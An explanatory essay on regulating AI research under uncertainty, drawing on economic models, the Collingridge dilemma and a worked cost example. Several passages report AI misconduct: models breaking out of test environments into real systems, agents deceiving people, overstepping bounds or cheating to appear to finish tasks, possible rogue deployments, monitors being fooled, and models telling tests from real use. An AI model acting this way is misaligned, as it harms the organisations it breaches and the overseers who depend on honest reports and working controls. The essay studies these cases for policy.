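# Can AI research be regulated effectively before its risks are well understood?

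## What would it mean to regulate AI research, and how much is known about its risks?

AI research is the work of creating or improving AI systems. It includes small experiments on algorithms, the training of large models, and the use of finished models inside the company that built them. Most of it happens before the public can use the result. The most consequential part is training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, do this work.

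Regulating AI research means setting rules for the work itself as well as for the products that come out of it. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the first wave of policy concentrated on testing finished models before companies deploy them widely. This wave included the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI and the strategy of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Rules that apply earlier have to be made with less knowledge of the risks. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are unknown and has become hard to control by the time they are known.

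### Where a rule could attach

A rule could apply at five points. The earliest is algorithm research, in which people, and increasingly AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own), test changes to how a model learns, often at small scale and with little hardware. A training run is larger and easier to see because it occupies a data centre for weeks or months while the model's parameters are adjusted. Internal use means the developer uses its own models, often unreleased ones, for work that includes building the next model. Publication lets other people copy papers, code or a trained model's parameters, and it can't be undone. Release makes the model available to customers.

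In practice these overlap. A model can work inside the company for months before any customer sees it, and its work there feeds into the next round of experiments and training. If AI systems came to do that research with little human involvement, this would be recursive self-improvement. Internal use is already extensive. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

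Rules on releasing AI models can miss harm that occurs before release, as incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 showed. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It later acknowledged that the system had accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got out of evaluation environments run by third parties and into the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reported all of these incidents in an article on a Senate bill.

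None of these harms depended on a customer. A law that applied only at release would not have covered them, and a law that required safety tests before release would have called for more of the activity in which they happened. The incidents are weaker evidence about what the models were inclined to do. Meta's began with an ordinary configuration error, and a security engineer might reasonably say that better isolation would have prevented it, though that remedy would still have to be applied inside the laboratory.

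A developer may build a dangerous model, by accident or in order to study it, and withhold it after its own tests reveal the danger. Someone can still steal the model or release it by mistake, as an essay from the Centre for Future Generations pointed out, citing the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, reached a related view after examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For risks from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favours periodic assessment of a whole company over the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

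### The tools, from mild to severe

Authorities can act on any of these stages with tools of very different force.

| Tool | What it asks of researchers | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Keep to a shared code, for example on leaving hazardous details out of papers | Reputation and peer review |
| Funding conditions | Meet safety terms in return for grants, contracts or computing time | Loss of the money |
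| Disclosure | Report set facts, such as incidents or how much AI speeds up the work | Penalties for silence or falsehood |
| Audit | Let outsiders check claims against models, data and staff | Findings that reach a regulator or the public |
| Licensing | Get permission before starting | Refusal or withdrawal of the licence |
| Liability | Pay for harm the work causes | Courts, after the event |
| Prohibition | Leave the work undone | Civil and criminal penalties |

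The ranking is rough. Funding conditions can strongly constrain a university laboratory but barely affect a company funded by investors. Liability forbids nothing, but the prospect of very large damages may deter a developer more than a lax licence would. Liability also depends on someone being left to sue and the defendant being able to pay, both of which are in doubt in the worst cases.

Rules can also be divided into process rules, which govern how developers work and what they must record or disclose, and substantive rules, which govern what they may do or build. Both kinds had been proposed by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI argued for a process rule that would legally require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed substantive rules in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 3 September. According to MeriTalk,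 the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a way of reviewing models, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Auditing falls between the two kinds of rule, and much of it is voluntary for now. Anthropic has said that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access remains at the companies' discretion while legal requirements take shape.

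### When a rule is effective

A rule on research is effective if it covers the dangerous work, changes conduct, and imposes a burden proportionate to the harm it prevents.

A rule's reach depends on which stage of AI research it covers and whom it applies to. A rule written for training runs, for example, may not cover a developer's internal use of the resulting model. Legislators usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation in a training run or on a model's tested abilities, and either threshold can be set at the wrong level.

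Whether a rule has changed developers' conduct is harder to establish, because developers also change for reasons of their own. The working time that OpenAI's researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and OpenAI says the growth picked up after its response to the Hugging Face incident. If a new safety law had come into force that July, its supporters could easily have credited it with the increase. A rule's effect is the difference between what developers do under it and what they would have done without it, and outsiders seldom see both.

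Regulating AI research can delay or prevent work, including research on safety. OpenAI surveyed its own researchers about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents were enthusiastic users at a company with a stake in the matter, so these figures are probably closer to an upper limit than a fair estimate of the agents' value. Still, a rule that stopped internal use of the agents for three months would be a serious loss to research, and a regulator needs some idea of how likely and how large the harm is to call that loss proportionate.

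### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much people know about possible outcomes varies. Under risk, they know the possible outcomes and the odds of each, as a motor insurer does. Under uncertainty, they can name the outcomes but have no reliable odds. Under ignorance, they cannot even list all the outcomes. An ordinary comparison of costs with expected benefits requires knowing both the outcomes and their odds. Under uncertainty, people have to use judgement to estimate the odds, and under ignorance they also have to judge how much to allow for outcomes nobody has identified.

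Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, traced much of the difficulty to the lack of stable limits on what AI can do. A decade earlier, it was easy to name simple tasks that people could do and machines could not. As such limits keep falling, AI systems might soon have almost any human ability, and the possible dangers multiply before anyone can observe them. He granted that it is hard to regulate a technology that does not exist yet, but added that waiting until the danger is well characterised could mean waiting until the chance of catastrophe is already too high.

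Of the main concerns about AI research, cyber misuse comes closest to a measurable risk, because attackers are numerous, they try often, and victims can count their losses. In January 2025 Karnofsky still listed automated cyber attacks among the dangers that nobody could yet observe. Eighteen months later, models had broken into real companies, though in botched tests and not on a criminal's orders. But odds calculated from last year's attacks quickly become outdated when attackers' tools improve this fast.

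Biological misuse is a case of uncertainty because the outcome is easy to describe but its probability is not known. Someone could use a model's help to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. The probability depends on how many people would try, how much a model's advice would help them, and where they would fail anyway. The UK institute and others have built tests of hazardous chemical and biological capabilities, but these tests measure only what the model can contribute, not how many people would try or where they would fail.

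Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them, lies between uncertainty and ignorance. Small forms of it can now be observed. In its first Frontier Risk Report, which the Progress Report summarises, METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

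The evidence behind that judgement is mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious steps to gain lasting power. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt, and current models do need to reason in writing on hard tasks. None of this evidence is enough to estimate the probability of a large-scale loss of control, which has no precedent.

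*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, is the nearest thing to a collective expert judgement. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report synthesises evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts found that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release, and that existing techniques reduce agents' failure rates, but not enough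 for high-stakes settings. The headline of heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) featured the finding that existing safety practices are insufficient.

According to the same summary, economists disagree substantially about how many jobs AI will displace in the long run. Experts have not yet settled how to assess the risk of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate topic that still needs research. The February findings also predate the summer's incidents. The report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that a single yearly report could not capture the pace of change.

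One worry about AI research is runaway acceleration, in which recursive self-improvement would push the research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. Four METR researchers recently spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on abilities that are easy to measure. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

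An outsider cannot settle that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. The present speed-up is therefore uncertain, though there is a published range for it, and much less is known about what would follow from it. Ajeya Cotra of METR told readers that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people who worry about such outcomes expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones, and many of their premises remain hotly contested.

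### What METR measured in November 2026

Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on measurements of what models can do today. On 20 November METR published new measurements of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

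METR times people on a set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It measures each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. In 2025 the longest horizon at the 50% level rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from The Information, reports new results that put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier chart had shown it doubling about every four months.

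Measurement has become harder partly because the tests have become too easy for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that the suite then in use had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and a test that a model nearly always passes cannot show how much more the model could do. The November suite therefore adds much longer tasks. But human attempts at long tasks are slow and expensive to collect, and METR had already found agents cheating in some long runs that appeared successful.

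The update also includes tasks without an answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored; in another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. Whether an evaluation counts as useful depends on the scorers' standards, so this result is less firm than the time horizons. It is consistent with Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found that an earlier speed-up was clear in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but cautioned that it may not have extended to work that is harder to verify.

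In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that would move the date on which a model reaches any given horizon about four months earlier or later.

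The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with what Google and OpenAI have published about agents at work inside their own companies. It estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the AI's favour to account for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The company says humans are still central.

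If real work followed METR's doubling rate, a gap of that size would close in about a year and a half. Naam thinks the real rate is slower and the gap is widening. A legislator who wants a rule in force before agents can do a week of research on their own is already late according to METR's chart, but has at least another eighteen months according to Naam's figures.

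## When is it better to act early than to wait?

A legislator who waits eighteen months before making a rule may lose nothing or a great deal. How much depends on what people learn in that time, whether any harm that happens meanwhile could be reversed, and how hard a mistaken rule would be to repeal. Philosophers and economists have studied this timing problem for half a century, mostly for pollution, land and nuclear power. More recently, several economists have modeled it for AI.

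### The Collingridge dilemma and its author's remedy

David Collingridge set out the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and that once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

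The risks of a young technology are hard to know because it is still changing, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that its effects become evident only after people have built it into products and spread it widely. In *When to Regulate AI*, Chesterman gives the example of a British royal commission that studied the motor car in 1906, before cars were common, and thought the main risk was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to cut them face economic and political obstacles.

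Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". It also put no limits on AI agents that act independently. Legislators were still able to correct the draft, and they added rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed in 2024.

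Many summaries of Collingridge's dilemma leave out what he recommended. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping other options open, which he regarded as three versions of the same advice. He put little faith in better forecasting, and he accepted that flexibility usually involves trade-offs. According to Genus and Stirling, he also thought that a system of many small units leaves society more room to change course than a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is hard to correct by that standard, because it depends on a handful of companies and huge data centres.

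Both AI research and the rules on it can involve steps that are hard to reverse. A developer that withholds a model's parameters can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are public. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement with little lost, whereas a ban may break up a research team that nobody can reassemble. Governments also need to learn from one another's mistakes, but Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that rivalry between states distorts that learning.

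### Option value

In 1974, two economics papers formalized the case for keeping options open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry studied irreversible investments more generally. Suppose a government can either flood a valley for a reservoir now, which it can't undo, or wait ten years to decide. If it expects to learn more about the valley's worth in that time, waiting has a value of its own, called option value, because the government can act on what it learns.

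Option value exists even for a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome. Henry showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

For research that might do permanent harm, this is an argument for restraint now. But regulation has irreversible effects too. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) considers both kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy, where society can't recover what it spends complying with a rule or easily restore an environment it failed to protect.

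A rule may also do lasting damage to the technology it governs. In the 1950s, researchers were pursuing dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962, according to Bryan and Teodoridis, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety regulation also favored them. Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although even at the time they did not look like the most promising design for safety or efficiency. The regulator may be only partly to blame. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites earlier work by Bryan that traced the industry's path to military criteria.

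Whether it is better to act early or wait depends on whether knowledge or harm arrives first. According to the climate chapter of *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and early action is best when learning is slow and tipping points may be near. The empirical studies it cites find that under realistic assumptions the risk of permanent damage usually outweighs the value of waiting, which supports a carbon tax soon. That finding doesn't carry over directly to AI research, because new models bring fresh evidence every few months and may bring harm just as quickly.

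### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers are invented, and the choice between acting and waiting is deliberately close.

Suppose a government is considering whether to restrict one line of AI research. The research is dangerous with probability p = 0.1. If it is dangerous and continues, there is a probability q = 0.3 that the harm becomes irreversible before anyone discovers it, causing a loss of L = 200 in the unit the government uses for all its costs. Restricting the research now costs c = 5 and removes the danger.

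If the government waits, its expected loss is p × q × L = 0.1 × 0.3 × 200 = 6. If it restricts the research early, its loss is 5, so early restriction is better, even though the research is nine times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

Now suppose the restriction may stay in place even if it is needless. It is needless with probability 0.9, and a needless restriction sticks with probability s = 0.2, for example because an agency or a protected industry has come to depend on it. If it sticks, it adds a further cost of K = 20. The expected cost of restricting rises to 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 8.6, so waiting is the better choice.

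The government could instead require developers to report incidents and let outsiders inspect their work. This monitoring rule costs 0.5, but it brings warnings sooner, which cuts q from 0.3 to 0.1 and the expected loss from 6 to 2. The net saving is 3.5, and the rule does better than both alternatives.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 × 0.3 × 200 | 6 |
| Restrict now, rule easy to lift | 5 | 5 |
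| Restrict now, rule may stick | 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 | 8.6 |
| Monitor now | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 | 2.5 |

The calculation leaves out the loss from restricting the research later if the danger is discovered in time. If that loss were 5, it would add 0.35 to the expected loss from waiting and 0.45 to the expected loss from monitoring, which would not change how the options rank.

With the other numbers fixed and a rule that may persist, monitoring has the lowest cost for any p between about 1% and 35%, so people who disagree strongly about the risk can support the same monitoring rule. Monitoring recovers its cost even if it lowers q only from 0.3 to 0.275. But if nobody acts on the warnings, q doesn't fall and the government has spent 0.5 for nothing.

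The result is less robust to increases in the possible loss, L. Immediate restriction becomes the best choice once L passes about 810. If L is 1,000, the expected loss is 30 from waiting, 10.5 from monitoring and still 8.6 from immediate restriction. Disagreement about L could explain much of the dispute between people who want disclosure and people who want a halt.

The comparison also depends on s, the chance that a rule sticks. If the legislature could lower s below about 0.056, for instance with a clause that ends the restriction unless lawmakers renew it, then at the original loss of 200 early restriction would again be better than waiting, though monitoring would still be better than either.

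### Does knowledge come from waiting or from use?

In the worked example, q is given, but economists who model AI regulation have to specify where knowledge about harm comes from. Their advice differs mainly because they assume different sources.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns about the risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate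 λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should adopt the technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. In the simple case where the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

O and N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, and g and G are their growth rates. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, δN is the damage, and ρ is the discount rate. The right-hand side is the chance that disaster strikes now and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by the present value of everything the sector would then lose.

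In one numerical example, the probability that the new technology will lead to a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen only to about 8%. The best policy under these assumptions is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the least dangerous sectors, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that it is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

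Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising conclusion that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little of a stream of benefits that keeps growing. The size of the effect depends partly on the growth and discount rates chosen. With a discount rate of 4%, the factor 1/(ρ − G), which multiplies lasting damage, is about 71 when the growth rate is 2.6% and 500 when it is 3.8%. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, and those sectors should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

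In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A tax tailored to each sector would correct both problems. If such taxes are impractical, a regulatory sandbox can still improve outcomes in the model by letting sectors with low potential for harm choose freely and making the rest wait until a set date.

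Gans objected to the assumption about learning. In his model people discover harm by using the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely the harm is to show. There are two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period, but if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If people can abandon the technology after the first period, the expected value of full adoption is

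b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where μ is the probability of harm and δ is now the weight on the second period. The last term is the reward for learning, since in the second period people keep the technology only if it has proved harmless. Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the probability of harm was below 25%. A planner who learns by adopting would accept a probability of up to about 39%. On this view a regulator who delays adoption also delays the evidence.

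The advice is less simple when adoption can't be undone. A planner who already leans towards the technology should then adopt it more slowly if there is a prospect of learning more about it than if there is none. A planner who leans against it may still want a limited trial, because good results would justify wider use later. Gans describes Acemoglu and Lensman as assuming that people can learn about the technology in a laboratory without adopting it. Under that assumption, learning never gives a reason to speed up adoption.

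Neither model fits AI research closely. Both describe the spread of AI through the economy, where damage comes only from adopting the technology and not from the research behind it. But the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, so a frontier experiment can be dangerous even as it produces knowledge. Gans's argument is most persuasive for experiments that researchers can contain and stop. It is much weaker if the first clear sign of harm might be a catastrophe. He had more familiar harms in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

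### Speed limits and deadlines

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) covered only learning by doing. Their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that scales up a technology in steps it can't undo and learns both from each step and from the passage of time. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares more about the gains, relative to the harms, than society does.

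Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale the technology by each date, which the regulator revises as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. They prove that no tax or other rule in their model gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows or wants.

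If the firm goes up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. If the firm goes more slowly, it has seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, any reason good enough to slow the firm is good enough for society too. The paper also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator will never have reason to abandon partway through.

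The theorem doesn't settle where to set the limit, who should decide or how to enforce it, which Koh and Sanguanmoo say remain matters for democratic debate. A speed limit also requires the regulator to measure how fast the technology is moving, and METR's trouble with its tests shows that this is getting harder.

They judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, and that summer's incidents soon made the claim about harm harder to defend. Those incidents don't show that a pause in 2023 would have been wise, but hindsight is a poor test of whether acting or waiting was the right decision. In the worked example, a restriction that is easy to lift is a better choice than waiting, even though it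 turns out to be needless nine times in ten.

People can use time to build protection as well as to learn whether a danger exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who makes two promises about the period in which AI takes over AI research. The monthly chance of catastrophe must stay under a ceiling, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would catch up in about that time. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

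In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, it alone would take more than 30 months, and the two promises would be incompatible.

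A company could come close to this limit by doing safety research first and then following its original development path, because computing power keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, rather than half, to repeat the original schedule, and can use much of the rest for safety. Gan calculates that this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers would give up 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

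The 75% figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, whose judgements also supply most of the other inputs. The paper is useful mainly for its structure, which shows that a pause without productive safety research achieves little, and that a regulator who starts late can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

### The precautionary principle

All of these models need a probability of harm, or at least some limit on what is unknown. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where no reliable estimate exists. Governments adopted a well-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration doesn't specify which measures a government should take.

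Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The 2023 open letter came close to this in saying that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer defend the opposite default, "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

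Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others. In AI, for example, Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, a limit on model size could block the technology that would make AI safer. The Rio version largely avoids Sunstein's objection, because a government can't call a measure cost-effective without comparing the risks of acting and of not acting.

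Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle, called maximin. When some outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate their probabilities, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Tokson (2024) applies this rule to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. AI Snake Oil argues that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this standard would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that governments already act on risks they can only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change.

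Maximin gives a different answer from expected cost in the worked example. The worst case is a cost of 25 if the government restricts the research, 200 if it waits and 200.5 if it monitors, so maximin favors restriction and ranks monitoring last. The ranking would be the same if the research had a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, because maximin doesn't use probabilities. Tokson avoids this by requiring a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but judging what counts as nontrivial requires a rough estimate of the probability.

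He thinks experts can estimate the risk by breaking the problem into parts. They can estimate separately whether people will build AI more capable than themselves, whether its aims will conflict with human interests, and whether it would then displace humanity. They can draw on precedents for each part, including chess programs, misbehaving AI systems and extinctions caused by invasive species. These precedents make the risk hard to dismiss, but they are too loosely comparable to show how large it is. The three estimates are therefore rough guesses, and multiplying them doesn't make the result more precise.

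Bryan and Teodoridis would instead restrict developers in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and otherwise rely mainly on making developers pay for damage afterwards. Their approach protects experiments that might solve the problem. It offers the least protection against the catastrophes the narrower principle was designed for, because no court could award adequate damages after one. But if a restriction could hand the lead to a less careful rival, acting early also has a catastrophic worst case, and the narrower principle's maximin reasoning no longer favours it.

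## How much evidence of harm should a rule require?

A government that has weighed the costs of acting early must still decide how much evidence of danger to require before it acts. California faced that decision in September 2024, after its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off the models they directly controlled.

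The governor vetoed it. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted a law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting and to draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which presumably means a study of how its abilities are likely to develop. But he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

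A trajectory analysis is a forecast, so Newsom was asking for less than proof of past harm. His other test, whether a system is deployed in a high-risk setting, fits AI research badly because a model under development has no deployment setting, though it can still do harm during tests.

### The case for a high bar

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers set out the best-known version of the demand for evidence in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal". If it means rules that are expensive or hard to undo, their argument is similar to the earlier one about restrictions that persist.

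One proposal is for researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats the contents of a library book adds little marginal risk, even if the book is alarming. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, made a similar argument for the bill. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it covered, and that the question was whether large models should make it easier to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon.

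Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, made a more radical case with Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by reasoning from a reliable theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, so estimates of that risk rest on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them put it at 12% or more. The median among people with a record of accurate forecasts was 0.38%.

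A good forecasting record would not settle who is right, because someone could habitually exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without being detected. If one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%, their scores differ only on the rare events, and only slightly. With a floor of ε, the average gap under a common scoring rule is of order ε², while the random error in an average of N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million when the floor is 1%.

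In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty can also be a reason to restrict it. The essay also claims that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but nobody has a track record of making that kind of estimate either. Tokson rejects the argument from uncertainty but accepts that policymakers might decide against a rule if they judge that the benefits of the AI innovation it would impede outweigh AI's harms.

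Requiring a rule to help even when the risk is negligible is a stricter test than it looks. In the worked example, monitoring was cheaper than waiting only if the research had at least about a 1% chance of being dangerous. To be worthwhile even if the research poses no danger, a monitoring rule also needs some everyday use, such as exposing ordinary security failures.

### Why the existing evidence may be skewed

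In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that the evidence now available is a biased sample, so legislators who wait for more of it will systematically neglect some dangers.

Companies know the most about their models and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it.

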